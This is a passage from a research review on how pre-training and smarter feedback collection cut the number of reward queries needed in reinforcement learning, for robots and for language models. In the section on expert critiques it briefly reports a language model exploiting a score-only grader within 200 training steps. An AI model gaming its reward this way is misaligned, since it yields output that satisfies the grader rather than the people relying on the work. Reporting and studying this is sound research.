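On two of the tasks, practising with the fitted reward model gave worse results than not practising. On the same two tasks, S3G did better than practising with the true reward, probably because its learned reward gives more guidance along the way. In the jumping task, S3G used 600 samples with reward, collected with a wall 0.2 metres high, and 1,400 samples without reward, collected with a wall 0.5 metres high. These changes are narrow, and each task had three runs. S3G would have nothing to imitate in an environment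 that called for a completely different solution.

### Is the pre-training at fault?

Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) argue in *Freeze, Don't Clone* that when performance drops during fine-tuning, the cause is often the adaptation method rather than fragile pre-training. In one of the algorithms they studied, a pre-trained network proposes several actions and a value network picks the best. The proposing network normally keeps learning to imitate the data during fine-tuning. Once the old data are gone, it imitates the agent's own recent behaviour, so its proposals become less varied, the agent explores less, and the value network has less to learn from. Islam and colleagues froze the proposing network and trained only the value network. The table shows success rates on two tasks after a million steps, depending on when the imitation stopped.

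| Imitation stopped | Moving cubes | Ant football |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 85% | 71% |
| After 200,000 steps | 71% | 49% |
| After 500,000 steps | 53% | 50% |
| After 800,000 steps | 61% | 51% |
| Never | 40% | 19% |

The pre-training was the same in every row, so it can't explain the difference between 85% and 40%. But pre-training still matters, because freezing the proposing network no longer helped when the researchers replaced it with a simpler one that can represent only one preferred action per situation. Their agents had seen the task's reward in pre-training, so freezing may work less well after reward-free pre-training, when the value network starts with estimates for another reward.

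An experiment can test whether the fine-tuning method or the pre-training caused a loss by fine-tuning copies of one pre-trained agent with several methods, then repeating this with agents that had different pre-training. If an agent scores 60% before fine-tuning, 10% after one method and 80% after another, the first method caused the low score. If every method leaves one agent at 10% while another agent reaches 80% with the same methods and the same number of reward queries, the pre-training is the more likely cause.

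Sikchi and colleagues also tested what a pre-trained model already contained. They froze the policies of three behaviour foundation models and searched for a good task vector from a random start, using 3 million training steps. With the true reward, the search found better policies than standard task inference, so the models had learned useful behaviour that the inference missed. They also ran the search on stored data with the reward that the features could describe. If pre-training had been perfect, each policy would already have been the best for its own task vector, and this search would have found nothing better. It improved performance by 10–15% for two of the models, so this part of the loss came from pre-training. Such a search uses far too many reward queries to be practical for adapting an agent, but in a simulator it can show whether an agent that performs poorly needs better pre-training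 or only a better way to choose its task vector.

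## Does the same reasoning hold for language models?

Developers train a language model in two similar stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a very large body of text, without any reward queries. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, a person or a program grades them, and training makes the highly graded answers more likely. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and each grade is a reward query. Many developers add supervised fine-tuning between the two stages, training the model to imitate worked answers.

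The parallel isn't exact. The household robot explores to find out where its moves lead, but a model that only has to answer a prompt has no such need, since choosing a token just adds it to the text. The model also doesn't act during pre-training. It learns from what people chose to write, as a robot might learn from recordings of other robots, so it can't investigate what they left out. But people usually write with some purpose, so their text probably contains much more useful behaviour than an agent rewarded for novelty would collect.

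### One success in 10 attempts, or in 10,000

Text pre-training can still save reward queries, because reward training can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes produces. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. If the model succeeds with probability p, it needs 1/p graded attempts on average for one success. At the earlier invented price of 5 cents per query, a model that succeeds 1 time in 10 needs an average of 10 attempts, costing 50 cents, while one that succeeds 1 time in 10,000 needs 10,000 attempts, costing 500 dollars.

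The failures in between often teach the model nothing. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the training signal for an answer is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation).

If two answers in a group of 16 succeed, each success gets a signal of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every answer fails, every reward equals the average, so all the signals are zero. This happens in about 19% of groups of 16 when the success rate is 1 in 10, and in 99.8% when it is 1 in 10,000.

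Without pre-training, the success rate could be far lower still. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models that write each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81. A model that picked tokens at random would write a given move about once in 43 million attempts.

The 1/p rule applies to a single prompt with an all-or-nothing reward. Comparing two wrong answers can show which is closer to being right, and success on easier prompts can raise the success rate on harder ones. So a model that starts with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 on a hard problem may need fewer than 10,000 attempts at it.

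### Predicting text and covering good answers

It isn't obvious that learning to predict text would make good answers likely enough. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study this with a measure they call the coverage profile. For a number of attempts N, it is the share of answers in the data that satisfy

(probability in the data) / (probability under the model) ≥ N.

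A low share means good coverage. If an answer has a probability of 10% in the data and 1% under the model, the ratio is 10, so the model covers it for N = 20 but not for N = 5. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for success when the model writes N answers and a grader picks the best. They say that reinforcement learning probably needs some form of coverage too, but that this is less well understood.

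Average prediction loss, the usual measure of pre-training, can differ a lot from coverage. If one answer in a thousand is of a kind missing from the training sample, a simple model fitted to that sample gives that kind zero probability. Its average loss on new text is then infinite, even though it covers 99.9% of answers. Chen and colleagues prove that learning to predict text can improve coverage faster than the loss suggests, especially for long answers. But in one of their experiments, coverage sometimes got worse while the model's predictions were still improving.

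The theory also assumes that the training text contains good answers to the later task with reasonable probability. If people have written almost nothing relevant, predicting their text well won't help.

### Experiments that varied the pre-training

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) used generated arithmetic word problems to test how much relevant text is enough. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pre-trained small models on problems with 2 to 20 operations in one setting but only two-operation problems in another. They then gave all the models the same reward training, on 200,000 problems split equally between the settings.

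Reward training failed to produce the skill in the second setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data. At 1%, reward training worked even on problems with 20 operations. A small amount of very simple material was therefore enough to make the later rewards useful, and without it the reward queries in that setting were largely wasted.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a model with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and applied reinforcement learning directly to each copy. For the copy saved after 4 billion tokens, this raised accuracy on school maths problems from about 2% to 18%. For the copy saved after 10 billion, reinforcement learning alone did as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Some runs on copies saved between those points did not improve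 at all, and the reported scores exclude them.

Reward training alone was less effective on harder competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the pre-training made the gain from reward training much larger. A model four times the size started with a higher score but gained no more. This fits the coverage argument, since relevant text mattered more than general capacity. However, Bansal and colleagues trained every run until it stopped improving, so their results show what reward training can achieve after different amounts of pre-training, not how many graded answers the pre-training saved.

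The chess experiments come closer to measuring a saving. Shen and colleagues trained models with 5 million to a billion parameters on human games, then on worked solutions, and finally on puzzles with a reward for solving the whole puzzle. They fitted each learning curve with

score = a + b · log₁₀(C / C₀),

where C is the computation spent on reward training and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. A lower pre-training loss went with a higher score after reward training, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. The slope b also increased with the number of pre-training tokens. Suppose two models start level, but one gains 5 points for each tenfold increase in computation and the other gains 10. To improve by 10 points, the first needs 100 times as much computation and the second only 10 times. If the models are the same size and write answers of similar length, about the same ratio applies to graded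 answers.

Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a mathematics model with a billion parameters, tested after 10 to 200 billion tokens of pre-training. The fits apply only while scores are still rising, because the slopes flatten as scores approach the maximum.

A language model that starts reward training ahead doesn't always learn faster from it. *Mid-training* is an extra round of text prediction on material closer to the later tasks. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a mid-trained model began reward training about two points ahead on a programming benchmark and kept roughly the same lead after 20 steps. The paper presents this as evidence that the lead lasts through the start of reward training, not that mid-training increases how much the model can gain from reward.

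### Does reward training add new abilities?

If reward training can only reinforce what the model already does, it might never teach anything new. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@128 is 99.9%. After reward training, it always solves the first problem and never the second. Its pass@1 has risen to 50%, but its pass@128 has fallen to 50% because it can now solve only one of the problems.

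Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several model families, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Reward-trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems in 128 attempts before reward training than after it. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training they studied makes existing solutions more likely and doesn't create new ones.

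Lucky guesses could explain some of the original models' successes, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a school maths set, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes the wider conclusion and argues that reward training promotes correct reasoning. Cai and colleagues note that studies with this more optimistic view assess the reasoning as well as the final answer.

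Zhang and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They pre-trained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained copies of it with rewards on problems of varying difficulty. On problems within the original range, pass@1 rose but pass@128 didn't. Reward training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the original model solved only occasionally, also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20, which the original model almost never solved, by up to 42 percentage points. Training on problems that were already familiar or far too hard didn't have this effect. On this account, Yue and colleagues mostly tested skills that pre-training had already covered.

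Bansal and colleagues attribute the narrowing to supervised fine-tuning. In their experiments, pass@32 fell slightly when reward training followed fine-tuning on the same questions, but rose when reward training started directly from the pre-trained model. Fine-tuning can't fully explain the earlier result, because Yue and colleagues also started from models without separate fine-tuning in their mathematics experiments. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, which may be too few for the original model to catch up with the reward-trained one.

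On easy puzzles, reward training mostly strengthened correct moves that the chess models already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% to one of the models' top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. The evidence therefore suggests that new abilities usually develop from something the model can already do at least occasionally. It doesn't support a general rule that reward training adds no abilities.

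Cai and colleagues tried to supply that starting point where it was missing. In each of three rounds, they identified problems at or just beyond a model's limit, showed it a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, then applied reward training. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions provided extra information that the models might not have found through reward queries alone in any reasonable number of attempts.

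### When a program can check the answer

All the experiments so far relied on automatic checks. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, or run code against a set of tests, almost for free. In such tasks, developers mainly have to decide how to divide computation between pre-training and reward training. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reward training rose from 5% to 32% as the total computation budget grew.

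Cheap checks also allow methods that human judges could not support. Cai and colleagues had the model make three sets of up to 256 attempts at each problem to measure its difficulty, which meant up to 768 graded answers per problem in each round. At 5 cents per answer, three rounds would cost up to about 115 dollars per problem, not counting reward training.

Stories, research plans and advice have no such check, so someone has to judge them. Pre-training can probably save judgements here in a second way, because the reward model usually starts from a pre-trained language model too and already has useful features of the text. The studies below measure how much further a better way of asking can reduce the number of judgements. They all start from pre-trained models, so they don't measure the saving from pre-training.

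### Choosing which answers to compare

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) reduces the number of labeled comparisons needed by requesting a label only when the model cannot confidently predict which of two answers is better. Its method, ADPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. ADPO requests a label if the difference between the two answers' predicted rewards is below 1.5, meaning that neither answer has more than about an 82% predicted chance of winning. Otherwise, it trains on the model's own prediction.

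The experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters and 62,000 pairs of answers. The average in the table covers six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Training | Labels used | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 27.90 |
| DPO, stopped partway | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 30.17 |
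| DPO | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 29.72 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 28.51 |
| ADPO, lower threshold | 16,000 | 58.12 | 48.41 | 20.39 |

ADPO got a slightly higher average than full DPO with about half the labels. But ordinary DPO had gained almost as much after 35,700 labels as after 62,000, so stopping it early would have saved nearly as many labels. ADPO's lead also depends on TruthfulQA, since it averages about 0.3 points less than full DPO on the other five benchmarks. With 16,000 labels, ADPO's maths score fell well below its level before any preference training, which suggests that training on the model's own predictions can make the model worse when they replace too many real labels. Ji and colleagues say in their abstract for a 2026 conference that ADPO matches DPO.

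They also proved a bound for a simpler version of ADPO, but not for ADPO itself. The number of queries grows as d²/Δ², where d is the number of features that determine the reward and Δ is the smallest gap in reward between the best answer and any worse one. As in Kong and Yang's theorem, fewer queries are needed when the differences in reward are large.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger saving. Its 9-billion-parameter model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the extra answers require computation but no judgements. A set of 100 small networks, all attached to the same reward model, predicts which answer would win each possible comparison. The method then requests a judgement on the pair for which these predictions vary most. If a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment."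 would be nearly useless, while comparing "positive" with "Neutral." could settle which answer is right.

The method updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. Earlier methods of this kind tended to collapse after a while. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to the training signal of every answer.

The new method did as well with fewer than 20,000 comparisons as a standard one did with 200,000. At ten seconds per comparison, that would reduce the work from about 556 hours to less than 56. The standard method collected all its comparisons from the original model before training, so the measured tenfold reduction combines the effects of collecting comparisons during training and choosing them well. The researchers report that both helped a great deal.

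The paper also projects a much larger saving, of a thousandfold. Asghari and colleagues extended the fitted curves and estimated that a million comparisons with the new method would match a billion with the standard one. The experiments had 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the standard method's curve by a factor of 5,000, and a small error in the curve's shape could change the result enormously.

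A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, simulated the human choices in these experiments and also judged the final answers. It was trained on real human feedback and its choices included randomness, but real people may disagree or change their standards in ways it doesn't reproduce.

Comparisons are a poor fit for questions with one objectively correct answer. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* explains that existing methods that query during training need exponentially more samples as the range of the reward grows, and it proposes a method that avoids this. The exponential growth resembles the factor κ in the theorem by Zhan and colleagues, which becomes huge when one answer almost always wins. If an automatic check exists, a developer can avoid the problem by using it instead of comparisons.

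### Written feedback from an expert

A comparison conveys at most one bit of information, while an expert can explain in a written critique what is wrong and why. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether written critiques reduce the number of answers an expert has to judge. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. Stronger Claude models stood in for the expert, critiquing and scoring each answer.

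Ye and Benton used copies of the weaker models as graders during training. In the most successful method, they trained the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. They then trained the writing model on the grader's scores, pausing at intervals to collect critiques of the writing model's latest answers and update the grader. These updates limit the exploitation of reward models described earlier. In a simpler method, they put the expert's guidance into the grader's instructions without retraining it.

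They compared each method with a model trained directly on the expert's scores, which required on the order of 100,000 judged answers to train. The table shows how much of that model's improvement each method recovered.

| Model | Method | Improvement recovered | Reduction in expert samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Grader with the expert's original instructions | 8% | |
| Qwen3-8B | Guidance in the grader's instructions | Up to 35% | 50 times |
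| Qwen3-8B | Retrained grader, less feedback | About 80% | Up to 20 times |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrained grader, more feedback | 100% | 3 times |
| Haiku 4.5 | Grader with the expert's original instructions | 39% | |
| Haiku 4.5 | Guidance in the grader's instructions | Up to 35% | 30 times |
| Haiku 4.5 | Retrained grader | 100% | 10 times |

For Haiku 4.5, putting guidance in the instructions was no better than using the original instructions, so the 30-fold reduction has little practical value. Retraining the grader worked for both models, and the written critiques were essential. When Ye and Benton trained a grader for Qwen3-8B on the same amount of data but with only the scores, the writing model began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. A grader trained only on critiques did as well as one trained on both critiques and the expert's scores.

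Unlike Asghari and colleagues, Ye and Benton gained nothing from choosing which answers to send to the expert. Answers on which the grader was inconsistent or disagreed with the expert were no more useful than random ones. A critique may contain so much information that the choice of answer matters less, but they tested selection only with the weaker method of putting guidance in the grader's instructions.

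The number of judgements is still large for a person. The 50-fold reduction for Qwen3-8B used about 3,000 critiques, which implies that full recovery, at a threefold reduction, took roughly 50,000. If an expert needed ten minutes to read a 1,000-word story and write a critique, 50,000 critiques would take over 8,000 hours. The lighter version for Haiku 4.5, which also recovered the full improvement, started with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 at each update. Human experts might be less consistent than a single language model. The exact savings could also easily change, since there were two tasks and only one or two runs per method.
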